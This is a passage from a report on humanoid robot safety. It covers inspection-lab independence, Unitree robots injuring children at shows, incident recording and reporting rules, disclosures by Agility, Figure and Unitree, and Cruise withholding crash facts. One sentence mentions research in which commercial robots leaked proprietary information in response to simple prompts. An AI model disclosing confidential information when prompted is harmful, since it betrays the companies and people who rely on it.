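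ANAB classes the lab as a "Type C (second party) body". Under the 2012 standard for inspection bodies, a Type A body is an independent third party and may not design, make, supply or use the items it inspects, as European Accreditation explains. A Type C body can belong to an organisation that does some of these things, as long as safeguards separate inspection from the rest of the business, according to Cenosco.

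NVIDIA therefore inspects companies that buy its computers. It benefits when their robots reach the market, so it might be reluctant to fail an important customer. The lab also checks the customer's work against NVIDIA's own instructions. If those instructions gave too low a failure rate for a processor, a robot maker could follow them perfectly, pass the inspection and still have an unreliable safety function.

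In the lab's favour, ANSI, the American standards institute that ANAB belongs to, says in *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026) that the accreditation independently verifies that the lab meets international requirements for competence, consistency and impartiality. NVIDIA's engineers also know better than anyone how a customer might misuse its hardware, and it is useful to find such mistakes before the final assessment. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland is separately inspecting the IGX Thor computer and the Halos software, which should help catch errors in NVIDIA's own work.

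The arrangement is reasonable as preparation, and both NVIDIA and Agility present it that way. It becomes a problem if the final certifier accepts the lab's conclusions without checking them. NVIDIA says six certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions and SGS, recognise the lab as part of their process, but it does not explain how much of the lab's work they repeat.

The lab's current certificate expires on 2 January 2027, and the 2026 edition of the inspection standard significantly revises the division into Types A, B and C, according to ANSI. A warehouse operator considering Digit 5 would learn more than these labels show by asking Agility who issued the final certificate, which software version and safety functions it covers, and which tests the certifier ran on the robot itself.

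## Recording, investigating and reporting incidents

A certifier tests a robot before deployment. After that, learning about its safety depends on people recording what goes wrong, keeping the evidence and looking for the cause. Many of the publicly reported injuries from humanoids happened at shows in China, and nobody appears to have published an investigation of any of them.

### What remains unknown about the Unitree injuries

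On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, in north-west China, kicked a boy of about six in the stomach. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* (2026) says it was likely a G1 and that nobody has established the cause. A parent said that the boy was fine, that the person in charge of the park had been operating the robot, and that staff did not react. HK01's *有片｜新疆男童遭機械人踢中捂腹蹲地* (2026) reports that another parent supplied the evidence.

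The park hung up when the newspaper Dahe Daily called. The park also posted videos of the robot wearing a sign that blamed its martial arts master. Unitree does not appear to have commented.

The operator may have pressed the kick button without noticing the boy. Or the robot may have drifted towards the crowd during a fixed routine, since Sing Tao Headline describes it moving forward as it punched and kicked. It may also have taken an extra step to keep its balance and so reached further than usual. Training would help prevent careless button presses, and a wider cordon would help if the robot drifted. If the balance software was at fault, Unitree would probably have to change it.

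In February a G1 lost its balance in front of another crowd, and its flailing limbs hit a man in the nose as it landed. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* says he appeared to be the operator and had tried to stop the fall. The only explanation comes from Eren Chen, who says he works for Booster Robotics, another robot company. Chen thinks Unitree trained the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up again. That is plausible, because training that rewards only standing up doesn't discourage kicking a bystander. But Chen was judging only from the footage, and the robot's software may still have been trying to prevent the fall when the man grabbed it. If Chen is right, every G1 with the same software may have the fault.

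The best-documented case dates from 12 November 2025, when a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang and she lost four teeth. The museum told 紫牛新闻 that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026). The girl's mother says the family repeatedly asked for the operator's training records, the robot's logs and an investigation report, and received none of them.

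Anda Chuangzhan, the contractor that ran the museum, confirmed to 中国新闻周刊 that Unitree made the robot that kicked out four of a five-year-old girl's teeth (*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人*, 2026). The contractor settled with the girl's family in August 2026 on undisclosed terms, and the museum still puts on Unitree shows, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿* (2026).

An investigation that ends at operator error is incomplete because it does not explain why the robot could begin a spinning kick with a kindergarten class around it, or why, as the mother says, there was no barrier. The museum says the robot was rehearsing, not giving a scheduled show, while the mother says the class had come to watch it. Whoever let the children in during a rehearsal may have contributed as much to the incident as the operator.

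A barrier can also be too close to the robot to prevent contact. In March, a robot believed to be a G1 was performing inside a cordon in Shaanxi province when it swung its arm into a boy's face. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) reports that handlers pulled the robot away and that it carried on with its routine. Its software either did not detect the contact or did not make the robot stop.

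Public databases cannot fill these gaps, because they rely on the same press reports. OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international incident monitor, is dated nine months after the Xiangyang injury. It attributes the injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum says a person was operating the robot.

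### What to report, and who may report it

A company needs definitions that staff can apply without calling a lawyer. For the hypothetical warehouse humanoid, they might be:

- **Injury:** any physical harm to a person, including a bruise that needs no treatment.
- **Near miss:** an event such as a fall within two metres of a picker, if nobody is hurt.
- **Dangerous fault:** a failure that removes a protection or creates a hazard, even with nobody nearby, such as a person sensor that stops working.

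Unitree's new H2-X had a dangerous fault in October, when it lost part of a leg in a failed side flip at a company event. Unitree had not commented three days later, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). Engineers can investigate where the piece could have landed even if it hit nobody.

The company should rank events by the harm they could plausibly have caused. A punch that dents a refrigerator beside an employee, as Gruendel alleges happened at Figure, should rank with a serious head injury. A stumble in an empty test area only needs to be counted. Without some ranking, a laboratory whose prototypes fall 20 times a day would spend much of its time on paperwork.

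Anyone who sees an event should be able to report it, including contractors, remote operators, customers' workers and members of the public. A telephone number on the robot's back would be enough for a spectator. The robot should also automatically report falls, unplanned contacts and breaches of its speed limit.

A company can check staff reports against the robots' automatic ones. If the robots record 40 falls near people in a year and staff report 10, staff are failing to report three-quarters of these events. A rise in staff reports alone may mean more danger or more willingness to speak up. Tying a manager's bonus to a low count will probably lower the count even if safety doesn't improve.

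Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from pilots and others on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and it removes their names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Humanoid makers do not appear to have a similar shared system. One could help them, since each company's fleet may be too small to reveal a rare fault that several companies' robots share.

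### Preserving the evidence and finding the cause

Once the injured person is safe, staff should leave the robot as it is. Restarting it can erase temporary memory, and an automatic update can replace the software that may have caused the incident. The worker safety lead should disconnect the robot from the network and copy its logs, along with those of the remote control and any cloud service. A checksum for each copy will reveal any later changes. Staff should take photographs and witness statements the same day, and someone outside the team that ran the test should also hold a copy of all the evidence.

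Investigators put the logs, video and statements on one timeline and look for evidence that would rule out each possible explanation. If a learned controller was moving the robot, they can feed the recorded camera images and joint readings into the same version of the model. If the model commands the same movement, they can change one thing at a time, for instance by shifting the person half a metre, until the movement stops. This shows the conditions in which the model behaves dangerously, but seldom why it does so. If the replay produces a different movement, they should examine the hardware, the timing and the operator's commands more closely.

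Suppose investigators find that a warehouse robot hit a crouching picker because its person detector missed him. The company should slow or stop every robot with that version of the detector, at every site, the same day. The product safety lead then raises the likelihood of such a collision in the risk assessment, and engineers change the detector and add the scene to the tests that every later version must pass. Some robots will be off when the new software goes out, so someone has to check them one by one. The case should stay open until every robot has the fix.

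### What the event recorder should hold

An event recorder keeps the data that investigators need from just before and after an incident. Applied to the Unitree cases, its contents might answer these questions:

| Record | Question it could answer |
|---|---|
| Versions of the software, learned models and safety settings | Which other robots may have the same fault? |
| Operator input, with times | Did someone press the button for a kick? |
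| Commands from the learned controller and the safety controller | Was the fallen robot trying to stand up, and did anything try to stop it? |
| Joint positions, speeds and forces, and balance readings | Did the robot drift or stumble before it kicked? |
| Camera and distance-sensor data, with the detector's output | Where was the child, and did the robot detect him? |
| Connection, battery and fault messages | Did the remote control lose contact? |

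All these records need a common clock. If the remote control's clock runs half a second behind the robot's, a stop command sent just after the kick will appear to have come before it. The recorder also needs its own small power supply, since the fall or emergency stop it is meant to record may cut the main one.

Storage is not much of an obstacle. For a robot with 30 joints that records three 4-byte values per joint 1,000 times a second, and four cameras at 5 megabits a second each, the total is:

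30 × 3 × 4 × 1,000 = 0.36 megabytes per second from the joints

4 × 5 ÷ 8 = 2.5 megabytes per second from the cameras

Recording the ninety seconds around an event would take about 260 megabytes, and recording a whole eight-hour shift would take about 82 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory card.

TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that Wong Kam-fai, a Hong Kong lawmaker, asked whether the government would follow the approach of its drone rules and, as part of this, require developers to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. The minister, Sun Dong, promised to monitor the technology but did not commit to a rule.

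### Recording inside a home

In a home, the same recorder would film children, visitors and people getting dressed. A reasonable default is to keep the data on the robot and overwrite it every few minutes unless a fall, a hard contact or a stop command triggers a save. The robot could store body outlines and distances instead of full video, but investigators would struggle to see a spilled drink or a toy on the floor. Sudden-motion triggers would miss a scald or a slow squeeze, so the household needs a button that saves the last ten minutes.

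Deciding who should control the saved file is harder. If only the maker can open it, an injured owner depends on the company for evidence against that company. But a parent with sole access could delete the proof of having ignored a warning. One solution is to encrypt the file and have an independent body hold a second key, which it would use only after a serious injury or on a court's order. Visitors who appear in the footage have not agreed to any of this, which is a good reason to save as little as possible when nothing has gone wrong.

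### Who has to tell a regulator

In the United States, employers must report a worker's death to OSHA within 8 hours, and a hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye within 24 hours. Most employers with more than ten staff must also log injuries that need more than first aid. Some states have stricter rules. OSHA does not require reports of near misses, and these duties do not cover injuries to spectators.

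The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers products for the home and for recreation. A maker, importer or seller must report to it within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. A company that is unsure whether it must report can normally take up to ten working days to investigate. The duty can apply even if nobody was hurt, so a near miss with a NEO could trigger it. The duty doesn't cover warehouse robots, so a maker that hears from a customer that its robot broke a worker's wrist generally doesn't have to report the injury to any federal agency.

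In the EU, the Machinery Regulation will require two kinds of log from January 2027. The first records interventions in the machine and each version of safety software uploaded after sale, and must be kept for five years after the upload. The second records the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour, and must be kept for one year. The second requirement may not apply to a person detector that its maker trains once and then freezes, depending on how authorities interpret "self-evolving". Both logs are meant to show authorities that the machine conforms to the rules, and neither is a full event recorder.

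The regulation also makes manufacturers inform authorities when they have reason to believe that a machine they sold presents a risk. For consumer products, EU law separately requires reports of accidents that cause death or serious harm to health.

Security incidents have their own deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, or of a severe security incident. Makers must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A maker would therefore have 24 hours to report that an intruder had made its robot kick a child, but the act would not apply if the robot did so because of poor training data.

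| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype narrowly misses an engineer | No report to OSHA | Usually no report |
| A warehouse robot breaks a worker's wrist, with no hospital stay | The employer logs it | The employer follows national rules, and the maker reports if it believes the robot presents a risk |
| A hired robot kicks a spectator | The CPSC may hear, if the robot counts as a consumer product and the event suggests a reportable defect or risk | The maker reports if it believes the robot presents a risk |
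| A home robot falls beside a child without hurting anyone | The maker reports if the fall suggests a reportable defect or risk | The maker reports if it believes the robot presents a risk |
| An intruder takes control of a robot | No general federal duty on robot makers | The maker gives an early warning within 24 hours |

Whether an incident is reported depends largely on the maker's judgement of its own product. A company that attributes every injury to operator error may conclude each time that it has no defect to report. The venue or rental firm, which often has access to the witnesses and the robot, may not tell the maker about the incident.

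### China's identity codes

China has started by giving each humanoid a permanent 29-character identification code, through a platform that a standards committee under its industry ministry opened in May 2026. Two characters identify the country, four the company, six the model and 17 the individual robot, as 人民網's *人型ロボットに「統一ID」が導入* (2026) explains. According to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026), by June the platform had assigned codes to more than 28,000 robots from over 100 companies, and Unitree had connected all its machines.

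The accompanying standard requires companies to register every humanoid sold or used in China. Repairers need authorisation to replace a key part, and must link the new part to the robot's code and retest the robot. NewsGhana's *China Launches Digital ID System for All Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the platform also logs maintenance, types of use, joint wear, movement accuracy and battery health.

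Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee, told Xinhua that without reliable data it is hard to tell whether an accident came from misuse or a defect. The platform should provide some of that data. In Urumqi, the code could have identified the robot's model, and its maintenance history might have revealed a worn hip joint. But published accounts of the platform do not mention operator commands, camera images or the distance to the nearest person, which investigators would need to explain the kick. Nor do they mention a duty to report injuries or near misses.

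The standard requires all stored data to be erased before a robot is recycled. This protects households but could destroy evidence. The standard should make an exception for any robot involved in an unresolved injury, because disputes can last for months. The Xiangyang family was still negotiating nine months after the accident.

Experts quoted by 中国新闻周刊 want accident reporting, safety assessments and common operator training for robots in public places. The existing identification codes would make an accident register easier to build, because two reports about the same robot would carry the same number.

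### A crash-reporting rule for humanoids

The United States already has mandatory incident reporting for vehicles that, like humanoid robots, run on learned software. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems and certain driver-assistance systems. According to a 2026 NHTSA notice, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes after learning of them, and they report other crashes involving automated driving monthly. Individual consumers have no duty to report.

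NHTSA used to require companies to report the most serious crashes within one day and send an update on the tenth day. It relaxed the deadline to five days in 2025, as the law firm Sidley describes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Five days is probably soon enough to spot a pattern across a fleet, but too long to wait before securing a robot's memory. A humanoid rule should therefore require the operator to preserve the robot and its data immediately, even if the report comes later.

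The order covers crashes in which the automation was running at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand, so a driver taking over at the last moment does not exempt the company from reporting. Reporting rules for humanoids need a similar window, because a remote operator may take control, or someone may press the emergency stop, just before the robot hits a person.

Mandatory reports can still be wrong or incomplete. NHTSA found that companies had confused automated driving with driver assistance in earlier reports, and the robotaxi company Cruise withheld facts about a 2023 crash. A humanoid report would need to identify whether a person, a fixed routine or a learned controller was producing the movement, and include the supporting log. It should also list the robot's identity code and software version, and describe the injury or near miss and the protections in place. Serious injuries and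 failures of safety functions could follow the five-day deadline, while minor contacts and falls near people could be reported monthly. Both the maker and the operator should have to report, because a museum's contractor may know about a kick months before the maker does.

American politicians may extend the approach used for vehicles. In July 2026 the transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). No American agency has an equivalent role for humanoids. OSHA covers them at work and the CPSC covers them at home.

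The largest gap in the crash order is exposure. It does not make companies report how far their vehicles drive, so its crash counts alone cannot give a rate. For humanoids, running hours would be the obvious equivalent, but they can mislead badly. Consider two imaginary makers, one whose robots work mostly behind barriers and one whose robots work in homes:

| | Warehouse maker | Home maker |
|---|---|---|
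| Injuries in a year | 12 | 4 |
| Running hours | 3,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Injuries per million running hours | 4 | 20 |
| Share of hours with someone within 2 metres | 1% | 50% |
| Hours near people | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Injuries per million hours near people | 400 | 40 |

The warehouse robots cause ten times as many injuries per hour near people as the home robots, although they cause only a fifth as many per running hour. A customer thinking of removing the barriers needs to know the rate per hour near people. The injury counts are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The 95% range is about 210 to 700 injuries per million hours near people for the warehouse robots and 11 to 102 for the home robots.

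A maker could improve its reported incident rate by counting people five metres away as near, or by letting the detector mistake trolleys for people. The rule would have to specify what distance counts as near, and an auditor would have to check a sample of the robot's counts against video.

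## What companies disclose to customers, investors, courts and the public

How much safety information, such as incident rates, a humanoid maker has to disclose depends on who is asking. A large customer can negotiate for information and a court can order it, but the public mostly gets what the company chooses to publish.

### Customers

A warehouse operator needs to know the robot's remaining risks, its conditions of use, and what the maker has learned since writing the handbook. But much of what a buyer reads first is marketing. Agility Robotics' *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* invites customers to join a company "deploying safe, certified fleets", but the approval it describes is a field evaluation at one customer's site.

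In its launch announcement, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*, Agility Robotics says the earlier Digit passed an evaluation for industrial safety standards "administered by" OSHA. But OSHA has no specific standards for the robotics industry, according to Kowatek's *Figure AI details plan to improve humanoid robot safety in the workplace*. Agility probably means the General Duty Clause, which requires American employers to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. A buyer could easily think that a federal agency had set a test for humanoids and that Digit had passed it.

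In written testimony to the US Senate's commerce committee, Agility Robotics described Digit as handling materials "alongside human coworkers", but every Digit it has deployed works behind barriers. Both statements can be true if "alongside" means in the same building, but a senator would not infer that from the wording. Agility is more candid in its technical history of Digit, where it admits that safety was "far from a priority" while the company was a small research team.

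Companies also need to tell customers about software changes. Figure can update its whole fleet's software wirelessly, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*, so a customer's risk assessment could suddenly be out of date. The contract should require notice of any update that affects movement and let the customer postpone it. Figure also puts each new robot through more than 80 functional tests, including thousands of squats. These should catch early mechanical faults, but a customer would still have to ask how the robot behaves near people.

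The contract matters more when a customer rents a robot. Agility plans to charge about $8,500 a month for a Digit 5, including software and maintenance, and to keep ownership of the robot (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). Its technicians would hold many of the repair records. The contract should give the customer the right to see those records, to copy the logs after an incident, and to hear promptly about serious incidents at other sites. A company renting a thousand robots can insist on these terms, but a shop renting two will probably have to sign the standard contract.

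Some of Agility's customers have a stake in the company. Sankar (2026) calculates in *Agility Robotics* that nearly two-thirds of the company's 2025 revenue came from related parties such as its investors. The unnamed buyer of 1,000 Digit 5 robots is also receiving warrants, or rights to buy Agility's shares, that take effect as the robots go into service. That buyer may still demand good safety evidence, since its own workers will be near the robots. But it gains from each deployment, so its approval is weaker evidence for smaller buyers who might rely on it than approval from a buyer with no stake in Agility.

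### Investors

Unitree and Agility went public in 2026, so investors have had more to read about them than about private competitors. Unitree opened its share sale on 10 August, offering about 40 million shares at 150.80 yuan each to raise about 6.1 billion yuan, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

Unitree's draft prospectus, dated March 2026, has special risk warnings near the front that cover slow technical progress, slow adoption, trade restrictions, competition, the founder's voting control and falling margins (unofficial English translation from saranormous, 2026). Unitree also acknowledges there that the stability and reliability of the AI models still need verification. None of the warnings mentions a robot injuring someone or an intruder taking control of one, although a G1 had bloodied a man's nose in front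 of a crowd the month before.

Compensation for one injury is probably too small to matter to Unitree's investors, but a fault shared by the whole fleet could matter. Unitree shipped about 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and they brought in 867.8 million yuan, according to DealStreetAsia's *Humanoid robot maker Unitree targets $9b valuation in Shanghai IPO*. The company's net profit for the year was 288 million yuan, so refunding a third of those robots would have cost about as much as it earned. A software fix would be far cheaper, but investors can't tell whether a fix or refunds would be more likely without some account of the incidents.

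UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, has been listed in Hong Kong since December 2023. The exchange's reporting code requires listed companies to publish each year the share of their products recalled for safety or health reasons, the number of work-related deaths and the days lost to work injuries, or to explain why they have not. It doesn't require them to report near misses or injuries to spectators.

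Agility's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forecasts about 800 Digit 5 robots in operation in 2027 and 7,000 in 2030. General sales are due to begin only at the end of 2027, so most of those 800 would have to go to early-access customers or arrive in the last few weeks of the year. If safety testing delayed a rented fleet of 800 by six months, the lost rent would be:

800 × $8,500 × 6 ≈ $41 million

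Agility's net sales in 2025 were $1.8 million. The evidence Agility needs before it can remove the barriers therefore matters to investors as well as workers, and the company has not published it.

At the Digit 5 launch, Agility's chief executive cited more than $300 million in orders. GeekWire found in the fine print that the figure depends on Agility hitting certain milestones. In its October announcement, Agility Robotics (2026) says the orders also depend on "product features and/or specifications". If working without barriers is one of those features, the orders depend on safety evidence too.

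### When a changed plan misleads investors

American law forbids anyone selling shares, including shares in a private company, to make false statements about things that are important to investors. It also forbids true statements that mislead because of what they leave out. Saying nothing about a subject is often lawful. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not break the main anti-fraud rule, though other rules may require disclosure. Companies therefore have an unfortunate incentive not to mention safety, because showing investors a safety plan creates a legal risk that they could avoid by staying silent.

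A humanoid maker might show investors a plan to have its emergency stop certified before any robot leaves the laboratory. If the company has already decided to skip the certification, the plan is false when presented. If it drops the certification a week later, while the investors are still deciding, it should tell them before they pay. If it drops the certification a year after the investment, courts differ on whether it has to inform the existing investors, but it can't show the old plan to new ones. How this applies to Gruendel's allegation that Figure "gutted" its roadmap depends on the dates, which the press accounts leave unclear.

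A company's forecasts normally get some legal protection if it labels them as forecasts and warns what could go wrong. Since 2024, SEC rules have denied that protection to companies that list by merging with a cash shell, as Agility did. Agility therefore has a particular reason to tell investors promptly if safety work delays its robots.

### Courts

A new EU Product Liability Directive changes what an injured person can obtain from a manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules.

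Under the new directive, an injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they get more help proving this. If a warehouse robot hits a crouching picker, for example, the picker must first give the court enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as medical records and a colleague's statement. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, which might include the robot's logs, test reports for the person detector and the record of the last software change. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document.

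If the maker doesn't comply, the court must presume that the robot was defective, though the maker can try to rebut this. The same presumption applies if the robot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the picker suffered, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury.

The directive partly offsets any incentive for a company to keep no logs so that it has none to disclose. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect, or the causal link, if the injured person shows that it is likely. This should help people injured by a learned controller, because often nobody can explain why it commanded a particular movement. A company without logs would also struggle to rebut the presumption.

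Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the warehouse operator can't use it to claim for damaged stock. National courts will decide how much evidence makes a claim plausible, and their standards may differ at first.

In the United States, each side of a lawsuit can demand the other's documents, and a party that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant evidence, including any relevant robots. On 30 September 2026, Figure AI announced in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that it was retiring its Figure 02 robots and had some of them jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry. Figure wanted to protect its proprietary hardware, and said that taking each robot apart would delay its next model. Gruendel's impact tests used a Figure 02, so that robot and its recordings could be evidence in his suit. There is no sign that Figure melted that robot. Still, before destroying a fleet,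 a company with a pending safety case should list the robots it has to keep.

### Security researchers

Outside researchers often find security flaws before the maker does. They usually report a flaw privately, give the company a fixed period to repair it (90 days is common), and then publish it, a process that works only if somebody at the company responds.

In March 2025, two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, revealed that Unitree's Go1 robot dog came with a remote-access service that outsiders could misuse. Unitree then shut the service down. In May they reported a different flaw to Unitree, in the wireless set-up of several newer models, including the G1 and H1 humanoids. Anyone within Bluetooth range could take control of a robot, and a compromised robot could attack others nearby. The researchers say Unitree stopped replying in July, and they published their findings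 in September. Before the end of that month, Unitree said publicly that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them to users soon.

Unitree seems to have responded publicly faster after publication than during four months of private contact, though it may have been working on the fixes without telling the researchers. Either way, its customers had robots with an unrepaired flaw and were not warned. Also in September, the Spanish company Alias Robotics reported that a G1 was sending operating data to remote servers every five minutes without notifying its owner.

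A published vulnerability policy would name a contact, promise a reply within a few days, set a deadline for fixes and assure good-faith researchers that the company won't sue them. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to have such a policy. For a humanoid, the policy should also cover what owners should do until a fix is available, which may mean keeping people away from the robot or switching it off.

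### The safety reports Figure promised

Figure made the most specific public promise of any humanoid maker. On 28 January 2025, Gruendel announced the Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety on LinkedIn. The centre was to be at Figure's headquarters in Sunnyvale (Culverhouse, 2025, *Figure AI intends to ship 100,000 humanoids by 2029*). Its tests were to include the AI's behaviour and the detection of four-legged pets, and its quarterly updates would describe the test procedures and the fixes for hazards. "We will summarize our successes and failures," Gruendel wrote, and heise reported that there would be a list of the failures.

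Gruendel justified this by writing that the public is "often at the mercy of the technology experts" when judging whether such a robot is safe. He also announced that Figure had finalised a plan with an OSHA-recognised laboratory to certify the battery, electrical system and safety control system.

Seven full quarters had ended by 5 December 2026, so seven reports should have appeared. A web search and a news search in early December turned up none. Neither covered everything on Figure's own news page, so they could have missed a report that the company posted there without publicity. These are the nearest things to it:

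- 30 June 2025: Gruendel's LinkedIn post praising the company's approach to safety and its new battery.
- After the BMW trial: Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, which identifies the forearm as the robot's top hardware failure point and explains how Figure redesigned the wrist electronics.
- 30 September 2026: the announcement that Figure was retiring the Figure 02, the model it had invited customers to suggest safety tests for.

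The BMW account is useful on reliability, but it doesn't show whether a failing forearm ever dropped a part or moved unexpectedly near a worker. Gruendel's dismissal in September 2025 could explain why no reports came afterward, but not why none came in the first two quarters, when he was still in charge and might have been expected to write them.

Without company reports, the public has to rely on database entries such as the OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), which repeats Gruendel's allegation about the robot's force but gives no measurement.

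### What eight companies have made public

The table shows what the search had found by 5 December 2026. A dash means the search found no public document, though the company may still have one. The search was most thorough for Figure and Agility, so a dash is less informative for the other companies.

| Company | Named safety lead | Safety report | Certificates with scope | Incident data | Model documentation | Vulnerability policy |
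|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agility | – | History of Digit's safety design, without test results | Field evaluation at one site, laboratory unnamed | Running hours only | Principles, no scores | – |
| Figure | Gruendel, until September 2025 | Promised quarterly, none found | Plan announced, no certificate found | – | Descriptions of Helix's abilities | – |
| 1X | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Unitree | – | – | – | – | Some open-source software | Statement on fixes in 2025 |
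| Apptronik | – | – | – | – | Google DeepMind's model card and test scores | – |
| Boston Dynamics | Federico Vicentini, as of 2025 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tesla | – | – | – | – | – | Reward scheme for flaws in its vehicles and energy products |
| UBTECH | – | Yearly report under Hong Kong's code | – | The code asks for recalls and staff injuries | – | – |

The incident column has the least information. Agility has published running hours, but calculating an incident rate also requires a count of injuries or near misses, which no maker here appears to have published. Apptronik's entry for model documentation comes entirely from its supplier.

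A filled cell doesn't necessarily mean a safer robot. Agility and Figure have more filled cells partly because they sell to large industrial customers and have received more press attention. A buyer could still use the columns as a list of questions to ask companies, because a company that has a document but hasn't published it can share it privately.

### What Cruise did not tell regulators

On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries.

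Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. They tried to play a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it aloud, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it. More than 100 Cruise employees already knew about the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and its early public statements described the car only as braking hard.

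California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the causes included poor leadership, errors of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive anyone; they had wanted to let the video show what happened instead of describing it themselves.

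In an agreement with federal prosecutors in November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. It had already agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and $112,500 to California's utilities commission, which also regulates robotaxis. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

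The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, which General Motors could easily afford. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more, because it could no longer run its driverless service in its main market. No American agency issues permits for humanoids, so a maker that hid a similar fact would not face that sanction. The CPSC could pursue a recall of a home robot, but a recall usually takes longer than suspending a permit.

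Cruise's omission also suggests that a humanoid incident report should cover everything the robot did until somebody secured it. The car caused some of the harm after the first impact, while carrying out what its software treated as a safe response. A humanoid that falls on somebody might likewise injure them again as it tries to stand up.

### The case against openness, and the replies

Companies need to keep some information secret, such as training data and the design of a hand. Their first objection to publishing more is that it would give away trade secrets, but a competitor learns little from an injury count and could buy a robot and measure how hard the arm hits. Secrecy is also less reliable than companies may assume. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which commercial robots disclosed proprietary information in response to simple prompts.

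A company could protect its real secrets by filing its drawings and source code confidentially with a regulator and publishing only the results. European authorities can already demand a maker's technical file, but American humanoid makers have no equivalent agency to file with. Eide and Holt propose storing a digital fingerprint of each signed assessment in a public ledger. A company could do the same with a confidential safety roadmap, to prove later that nobody had altered it after investors saw it. Eide and Holt acknowledge that a fingerprint would not show that an assessment was any good.

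Lawyers also object that a published list of failures helps people sue. They are right, and a company that publishes candidly may face claims that a secretive competitor avoids. American evidence rules reduce this risk a little, since a claimant generally can't use a later repair to prove that the original product was defective, but they don't necessarily protect the company's own analysis of what went wrong. In Europe, the new directive makes secrecy riskier, because a company that withholds evidence from a court may lose the argument over the defect. Warning customers about a known limit can also help a company defend itself if they ignore the warning.

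The most persuasive objection is that published numbers can mislead, as injuries per running hour did for the two imaginary makers. A standard format that defined an injury, a near miss and an hour near people would fix much of this. Eide and Holt also want assessments to report each ability separately instead of giving a single score, which would make it harder for good housekeeping to mask poor safety. Their company would benefit if the industry adopted its scheme, but that doesn't weaken their argument against single scores.

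An independent auditor could then check the numbers. Quinn Emanuel's report on Cruise shows that a reviewer paid by the company can be useful but has limits. The report was critical enough to embarrass Cruise, which published it, but prosecutors still obtained an admission that went further. An auditor of humanoid incident data should be free to choose which logs to inspect, and the company should not be able to edit the public summary.

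Even without a standard reporting format, each maker could publish a list of serious injuries involving its robots, the scope of its certificates, its robots' conditions of use and the greatest force an arm can exert after a software fault. These facts are useful without comparison between companies, whereas rates and rankings require makers to count the same things first.

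## How commercial pressure weakens safety practice, and what resists it

Little of the safety work described so far is technically difficult. A hazard log, a signed release or a published list of injuries takes some staff time and occasionally causes a delay. But delay is hard for a humanoid company to accept while it competes with faster rivals and spends its investors' money. This pressure can weaken safety through small decisions that each look reasonable to the person making them, even if nobody orders staff to ignore safety.

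### Money that depends on a demonstration

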